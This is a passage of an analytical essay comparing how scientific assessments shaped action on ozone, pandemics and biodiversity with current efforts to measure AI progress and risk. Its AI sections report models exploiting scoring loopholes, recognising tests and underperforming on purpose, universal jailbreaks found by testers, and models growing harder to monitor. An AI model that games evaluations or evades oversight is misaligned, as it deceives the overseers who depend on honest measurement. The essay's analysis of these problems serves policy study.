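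The protocol required regular reviews of its limits, and from 1988 the UN Environment Programme organised four expert panels to inform the reviews, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The panels' reports went directly to the member governments "unedited and uncensored", according to the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), without anything like the IPCC's line-by-line approval. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the science panel among the precedents for an AI commission.

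A summary of the first four reports went to a working group in Nairobi in August 1989, ahead of the first full review in London in June 1990. A NOAA chronology pairs the assessments with the treaty's revisions.

| Assessment | Treaty decision that followed | Limit on CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by about 1999 |
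| Ozone Trends Panel, 1988, and first panel reports, 1989 | London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Second scientific assessment, 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

As with the IPCC, the sequence alone proves little, but the technology panel's work is better evidence. In 1979 two serious American studies concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% (in one study) or 50% (in the other), whatever it was willing to pay. Supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry on this. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article by the policy scholar Edward Parson in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains how the panel obtained that knowledge. The panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs and put them in separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. It mixed people with competing commercial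 interests, so that anyone who exaggerated the merits of one product faced experts from rival firms. Until 1990 it excluded the CFC producers, whom negotiators distrusted after years of obstruction.

The panel repeatedly found that countries could cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals faster and further than anyone had thought, and its findings usually proved right or slightly too cautious. Companies lent it their best engineers mainly because the protocol already required them to halve their use of the chemicals and they needed help to comply. Agreement about what was feasible therefore came after the decision to act, and largely because of it. By Parson's account, use of the chemicals fell by about 95% in 15 years.

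### How much the assessments mattered

Benedick considers scientific consensus essential, calling an accepted body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution" among governments whose positions had seemed irreconcilable. But he also says the treaty imposed real costs based on theories rather than proven facts. Both statements can be true if the governments agreed on a description of the risk that included its uncertainties. He gives much of the credit to scientists who left their laboratories and worked directly with diplomats.

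In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, Parson argues more narrowly that official assessments gave scientific findings an influence over policymakers that even well-known, verified findings did not have on their own. He emphasizes an authoritative body putting scientists' agreement on record, rather than the agreement itself, which Benedick emphasizes.

The two assessments of the 1980s are a partial test of Parson's argument. The treaty followed the second, even though the projected loss had fallen from as much as 15% in the first to about 9%, under somewhat different assumptions. Evidently, a worsening forecast did not prompt governments to act. The second assessment had wider international backing, which fits Parson's argument.

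American industry's position had also changed by 1987, however. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. Grundmann says American producers, already subject to the spray-can ban, complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage and wanted everyone to face the same rules. Both explanations could be true, and neither account gives evidence of which motive was stronger.

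Grundmann denies that a unified assessment was essential, and cites the spray-can ban as evidence that governments can act without one. This is a good argument about domestic measures, but it is less persuasive about the treaty, because the governments negotiating it had *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* available.

The later revisions may also have an explanation other than the panels' influence. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, summarises the view of a contributor, Szell, that bargaining favoured stricter limits in any case. Governments that wanted strong controls pressed for decisions when public concern was high, and nobody reversed those decisions when concern faded. These governments could also open with extreme demands and retreat to a limit still stricter than the old one, while their opponents could never ask for a limit weaker than the existing one.

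### A pandemic that experts expected

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, and that the world was not prepared. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in China that December.

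No government could have rebuilt its health system in three months, so the report alone is an unfair test. But specialists had been giving the same warning for years. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, a commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine recommended spending $4.5 billion a year on preparedness, less than a dollar for each person in the world. The board found that 59 countries had written national plans by mid-2019 and that none was fully funded.

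Nearly all specialists expected another severe pandemic, but they could not say when it would come or which pathogen would cause it. That uncertainty made it tempting for governments to delay preparing. If such a pandemic arrives on average once in 50 years, a health minister who serves for three years has only about a 6% chance of facing one. Stockpiles and spare hospital beds cost money every year, but most ministers will leave office before a pandemic comes.

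A defender of consensus institutions could point out that pandemics had no equivalent of the IPCC. The board was a small group of political leaders, agency heads and experts, and governments did not approve its text. This is a fair reply to anyone who cites the pandemic case as evidence against panels, but the case still counts against the claim that scientific agreement is sufficient for action.

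Governments had a detailed measure of pandemic preparedness before COVID-19. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 using 140 questions on topics including laboratories, emergency plans and laws. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th and Vietnam 50th. In the first year of the pandemic, the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand and Vietnam had very few deaths.

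The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and likewise found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection or of death among the infected. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. But in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for the age of populations and for unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception.

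The index may therefore have measured something useful, but its ranking poorly predicted which countries would cope. It recorded what a country had in place more than whether its leaders would use it. Laboratories and emergency plans protect people only if officials act on them, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat whether or not people trust the government.

### Biodiversity: a panel and missed targets

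Biodiversity has a panel like the IPCC, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). Governments founded it in 2012, and their delegates approve its summaries line by line. They tried to improve on the IPCC model by having a 25-member expert panel oversee the scientific work and by drawing on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as published research. Velasco and colleagues note that reconciling these kinds of knowledge makes the work more complex, and that IPBES depends on constant fundraising.

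In May 2019 more than 130 governments approved the summary of the first global assessment by the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The assessment concluded that around a million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction, many within decades. It ranked changes in land and sea use as the largest cause, followed by hunting, fishing and other direct exploitation, then climate change, pollution and invasive species.

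In 2002 governments promised to significantly slow the loss of biodiversity by 2010, but they did not. In 2010 they adopted 20 new goals for 2020, the Aichi targets. The secretariat of the biodiversity convention reported in 2020 that the world had fully met none of them and partly met six. IPBES existed for most of that decade, but its global assessment came too late to have much effect on the result.

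In December 2022 governments adopted 23 targets for 2030, including the protection of 30% of land and sea. They could draw on an approved IPBES account of what was driving the losses, and the targets address all five of the causes it ranked. But each country decides its own contribution and faces no penalty for falling short. Countries were supposed to submit revised national plans by the summit in Cali in late 2024, but only 44 of the 196 parties had done so by its end. The panel may have helped governments write better goals, but there is little sign so far that it made them more willing to restrict farming or fishing.

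### Other explanations for the difference

CFCs were an unusually narrow target for regulation. Grundmann cites an estimate that five companies in four countries dominated world production, and nobody had to reorganise farming, transport or energy to replace them. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that ending their use was such a bargain that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. The diplomacy was also simpler. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* points to the small number of countries negotiating and the thaw at the end of the Cold War.

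These features help explain why ozone was easier than biodiversity, but not why agreement came in 1987. The same few companies made CFCs in 1977, and a decade of deadlock followed, so the small number of producers can't explain the timing. Cheap substitutes can't fully explain the treaty, because they were partly a result of it. Substitutes for spray cans were cheap from the start, but Benedick says the protocol's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, and that companies found cheaper solutions once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. AT&T, for example, helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit to clean circuit boards.

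Visible harm does not fully explain when governments acted either. The Antarctic ozone hole was dramatic, but nobody lived under it and scientists still disputed its cause. Epidemics before 2019 had done far more visible harm, yet governments let their preparations lapse between outbreaks. In *Ozone and climate scientific consensus and leadership* (2006), Grundmann argues that pressure from leading countries and public expectations of action mattered more than consensus. The United States pressed for strong ozone controls after imposing some on itself. No similarly influential country had done the same for biodiversity, and the United States has never ratified the biodiversity convention.

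The table below uses the strict standard of consensus and counts a step as action only if it required a real sacrifice. Climate and ozone each appear as several decisions because the evidence changed over time.

| | Costly action | Little or no costly action |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger and cause broadly agreed** | Ozone: phase-out of CFCs, 1990 and 1992. Climate: Britain's net-zero law, 2019 | Pandemics: preparedness before 2020. Biodiversity: targets for 2020. Climate: US rejection of Kyoto, 2001 |
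| **Danger or cause still in dispute** | Ozone: Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone: Vienna Convention, 1985. Climate: the 1992 convention, signed before the IPCC had attributed any warming to humans |

Every cell contains a case, so consensus in the strict sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for costly action. Under the looser standard, the Montreal Protocol moves to the top row, because governments had an international assessment of the mechanism and the likely scale of the damage. The bottom left cell would then be empty, and these cases would not contradict the claim that consensus is necessary. The American spray-can ban might still be a counterexample, but it was a domestic measure and substitutes already existed.

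Three cases cannot show how much a consensus raises the chance of action. Ozone and biodiversity differ in the number of producers, the price of substitutes, the number of countries negotiating and the clarity of the remedy, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these factors. All three dangers are also famous, so the sample leaves out problems that officials settled quietly.

The cases are also not independent. Benedick says that in the summer of 1987, while preparing for Montreal, he recommended that the United States propose an international assessment body for climate like the one for ozone. IPBES later copied much of the IPCC's design, including the government-approved summary, but biodiversity had no binding limits like those that had made companies want to help the ozone panels.

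## Is there a measurement of AI that could serve as the Keeling curve did?

Several organisations now track AI over time. METR, an American non-profit, tests AI models to estimate how long a task they can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports trends in its own test results, and other bodies keep databases of incidents in which AI has done harm.

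METR's chart has come closest to the Keeling curve in fame. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost it, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, the expert assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

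### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare AI systems, are a poor guide to what work a model can do in practice.

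METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so slow attempts count for less.

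METR then runs the AI model six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce. Some models get full marks by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task, so staff look for such runs and rescore them. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. It has the form

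p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which for this imaginary model is 30 minutes.

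AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time that the AI spends working. An AI can also fail at tasks shorter than its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

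### How wide the error bars are

In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the estimate literally.

The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. To find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had few that were long enough. The lengths of most of the long tasks were also estimates. METR reported in January 2026 that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

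Analytical choices also affect the estimates more when most tasks are too easy for the models being tested. In March 2026 METR explained that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less.

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human timings as uncertain instead of exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours might be 5 or 28. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human timing is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by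 that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Likewise, a faulty reference gas would have shifted all of Keeling's readings without hiding the rise.

This protection fails if the error grows with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

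Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found a different problem. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the time a task takes people is not a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. A model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

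### METR's figures for November 2026

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In METR's original trend, covering 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, which is nearly five doublings in 20 months.

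The new figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the change of tasks makes it unclear whether she was right in January or in March.

Kinniment and colleagues also say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". AI has improved fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest to test. Much research depends on judgement, such as choosing which question to study, and people have to grade it by hand. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered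 none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models have also improved at such tasks. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show the direction of change but can't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

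### An index, a government report and lists of incidents

Tracking AI progress over many years is difficult because models released years apart have hardly any tests in common. Old models score near zero on today's tests, and new models get almost everything right on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index links old and new models through the models released in between. It assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each test a level of difficulty, and it estimates all of these together from the available scores. If model B beats model A on an old test and model C beats B on a newer one, the index can rank C above A even though A never took the newer test.

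The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that nobody has shown that one point on any AI scale always represents the same difference in capability, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. Without equal units, a claim that progress has doubled in speed partly reflects how the scale was built. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and so does OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A company can include internal results that outsiders never see, so these versions are harder to check than Epoch AI's.

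The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarises two years of testing on more than 30 frontier models. It covers abilities that could be dangerous, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemistry and biology, and how well companies' safeguards work. The institute's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The UK government describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the testers got past the safeguards of every system.

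The institute's measures are closer to actual dangers than a general index is. But the time needed to break a safeguard depends on both the model and the testers' skill, and testers learn new techniques. The government intends to publish the report regularly, so it may become a monitoring record if the institute repeats the same tests, but one edition is not enough to show whether it will.

Incident databases are the only candidate that records harm directly. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly in February 2026, mentions two of them in its preliminary report, published that July. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology keeps one, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the other. The panel adds that EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

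A rising number of incidents does not necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. If the numbers of users and incidents both double, the risk to each user has not changed. The count also rises when journalists pay more attention or a new law requires reporting. A severe harm that has never happened does not appear in the database, so a government relying on it would have no warning of the first case.

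### How the candidates compare with the carbon dioxide record

The table compares the four candidates on the properties that made Keeling's record useful.

| | METR's time horizons | Epoch AI's index | UK trends report | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity in a fixed unit | Partly: hours of human work, but the tasks change | No: the size of a point is arbitrary | No: many separate measures | No: incidents vary in kind and severity |
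| Early and late values comparable | Growth rate more than level | For ranking models | Too early to tell | Only if reporting habits stay the same |
| Outsiders can check it | Mostly: code and data are public, some tasks are private | Mostly, except companies' own versions | With difficulty | Mostly |
| Can rise before the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unaffected by being measured | No | No | No | No |

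Time horizons are the best candidate overall. METR's chart goes back to models from 2019, but METR tested the early ones years after their release and has followed new models as they appear only since March 2025. The Keeling curve was the same age in late 1959, when Keeling had not yet published evidence of a rise, so it would be unfair to expect a 20-month-old measurement to have the authority of a 68-year-old one. It is harder to say whether METR's series can last, because AI tests lose their usefulness in ways that gas analysers do not.

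### Why AI tests age

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that its makers chose because they were hard for AI. According to the UN AI Panel, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. A test with scores that high is close to saturation, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the most capable models. Faulty questions may also account for much of the remaining gap to 100%.

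Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but this breaks the series. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version with 1,000 questions, and scores on it don't continue the old series. When NOAA changed its instrument in 2019, the new one measured the same gas against the same reference cylinders. AI researchers can run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, which helps them join the two series, but they cannot make the new questions measure exactly the same ability as the old ones.

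A test can also lose its value if its answers leak. Developers train models on text taken largely from the internet, which may include published solutions. A model that has memorised them can score highly without being able to solve similar questions. The usual protection is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check the test properly. Keeling and NOAA did not face this choice, because publishing a carbon dioxide reading does not change the next one.

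Another problem with more capable models is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

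The UN AI Panel lists deception as a separate problem because a model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose, whether or not someone instructed it to. Unlike air, which cannot detect an analyser, an AI model may become better at defeating a measurement as the quantity being measured rises.

AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, make measurement harder. Their behaviour depends on the software and permissions they receive, so testing the model alone may miss how an agent behaves in a company's network. Several agents together can also cause failures that none would cause alone, and the panel considers the methods of testing for such failures to be underdeveloped.

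In May 2026, the UK institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which examined how such changes might weaken supervision. The institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The panel calls the problem of acting on late evidence "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests testing models on work in changing environments and developing methods for inspecting what happens inside them. It also wants measurement to continue after release, using incident reports and anonymised data on how people use AI. These are sensible ways to get better evidence about today's models, but most would make it harder to keep a long series comparable, because evaluators would have to keep changing the tests.

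### What developers let outsiders see

The first problem the panel lists is that companies control the information. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results the companies choose to share. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its owner lets them, whereas anyone with the money and skill can sample the air on a remote mountain.

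METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what better access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR, which took no payment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

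METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

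Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

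Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would be useful to competitors. But a method that greatly accelerates AI research is both a warning for governments and a trade secret, so the evidence may be hardest to publish when it matters most. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't resolve that uncertainty without seeing the evidence.

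Interpretation matters because companies decide when they have met their own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

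METR often works with much less access. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied on remote use of the model and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This does not show that Anthropic changed any conclusion, but the arrangement is a weaker safeguard than the second measuring programme that protects the Keeling curve.

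### The missing link between capability and harm

Like a high level of carbon dioxide, a high time horizon is not itself a harm. Scientists needed decades to link carbon dioxide to damage. Charney's group made its estimate 21 years after the measurements began, and the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on the climate after 37 years. An uncertain link to damage is therefore not a good reason to dismiss an AI measurement.

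Keeling had one advantage from the start, because physicists already had reason to expect that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere, even if they disagreed about how much. For AI, even the direction of the effect can be unclear. A model that can spend the equivalent of several working days looking for flaws in software could help criminals break into a hospital's network, or help the hospital fix the flaws first. The result depends on who has the model, its safeguards and how quickly the hospital acts, and a time horizon measures none of these.

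No agreed theory connects capability to risk the way climate models connect carbon dioxide to warming. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers who sign it to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what they are.

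Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated the risks of nuclear power stations by breaking a possible disaster into smaller failures. Suppose a reactor core melts only if both a main pump and its backup fail. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000. The method works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail. General-purpose AI has too many uses and kinds of failure for anyone to complete such a list.

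Researchers are adapting these methods to AI. Some describe specific scenarios, such as a criminal using AI in a cyberattack, and estimate the probability and cost of each step. Others use Bayesian networks, which represent how each event depends on earlier ones and let researchers update the probabilities after new test results or incidents. Both approaches need probabilities that nobody has measured, so they rely heavily on experts' judgement, though a Bayesian network can show which judgements matter most.

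AI models' test results also differ from their performance in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted scores on a capabilities index into time horizons and got 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the leading models of September 2026. This was 133 times the figure he took from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the one for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. A gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, although part of it may come from Naam's conversion, since he did not use METR's own tests of the same models. Some of the work inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone to complete as set.

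OpenAI's results also suggest that the length of a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. To assess a particular danger, a government would need a test of that danger, because it could not infer the answer from a general trend.

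### Could a steady trend be enough?

Governments arguably don't need a theory of harm to see that AI is improving very fast. Most of the errors in the human timings have little effect on the doubling time, and the trend has continued through many generations of models. The trend is already useful for judging how soon rules will be out of date. If horizons go on doubling every 3.6 months, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to models whose horizons are about a thousand times longer than when drafting began.

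The trend is less useful for deciding how much to prepare for, because the growth rate has changed. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every seven months, it would reach about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, after two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Both would be a large change from today, and a careful government might prepare for either. But they differ almost tenfold, and the faster rate is based on a shorter record and on newly added tasks.

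Computing power looks like a better basis for a long record. An arithmetic operation is the same in 2026 as it was in 2020, so a count of the operations used to train a model has a fixed unit, and it has no upper limit. But the count measures an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same input. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them use more computing power when they answer. A record of initial training would miss both. Developers may also keep the figures secret, and nobody else can measure them directly.

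The same count of operations run in data centres would mean something different a few years later, because new engineering ideas can make each operation contribute more to a model's capability, whereas they do not change how much heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps.

Trends in AI can still trigger some precautions. A government could require independent testing of any model above a certain time horizon, or above a certain amount of computing power, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. If the threshold were too low, the main downside would be some unnecessary tests. A limit on how capable models may become would be far more expensive, and officials who proposed one would have to explain why the danger begins at that point on the curve, which they could not learn from METR's chart or a count of operations.

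## What do experts on AI risk disagree about, and could evidence settle it?

Governments have to rely partly on experts' judgement because test results do not show at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous. The question of whether AI is dangerous combines several disputes. Experts may disagree about the harm AI will do, how fast it will improve, whether people could control much more capable systems, or how seriously to take a small chance of disaster. They are already close to agreement on some of these questions.

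### Harms that most experts expect

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists for their forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters have usually been much less worried than AI experts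 about human extinction, so their higher figure here suggests that the two groups do not disagree about every kind of danger.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They considered AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each risk anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but the final ratings are not independent because participants have seen each other's arguments.

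Most researchers also accept that catastrophic risks deserve attention. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% also thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, since a person can think a risk deserves concern and still think that others exaggerate it.

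Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys, with thousands of respondents. In results published in 2024, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, according to Field. Those answers predate most of the AI agents now in use.

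### How fast AI will change the world

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

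Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the pace to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example from medicine. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. After that experience, a hospital has good reason to test the next system slowly, even if it is much more capable.

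The two camps agree more about what to do than their forecasts suggest. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, members of both agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need more capacity to track the industry. Kapoor and colleagues now want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected.

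One part of this dispute is whether AI can replace the best AI researchers. The answer should be fairly clear by the end of 2027, although a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested. It will take longer to learn how quickly hospitals, courts and ministries adopt such systems.

Most of the LEAP experts expect slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, and expected it around 2050 if it came. AGI here meant AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labour.

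The answer is harder to interpret because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so an expert who expects stubborn colleagues should give a later date. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its first LEAP report because of an error over a similarly framed question.

Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on how fast experts expect AI to progress. The May and June survey covered the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts' median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030. So two experts can agree on how dangerous a given system would be but give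 very different overall risks because they expect it at different times.

Averages also don't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), differences between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

### Whether people could keep control

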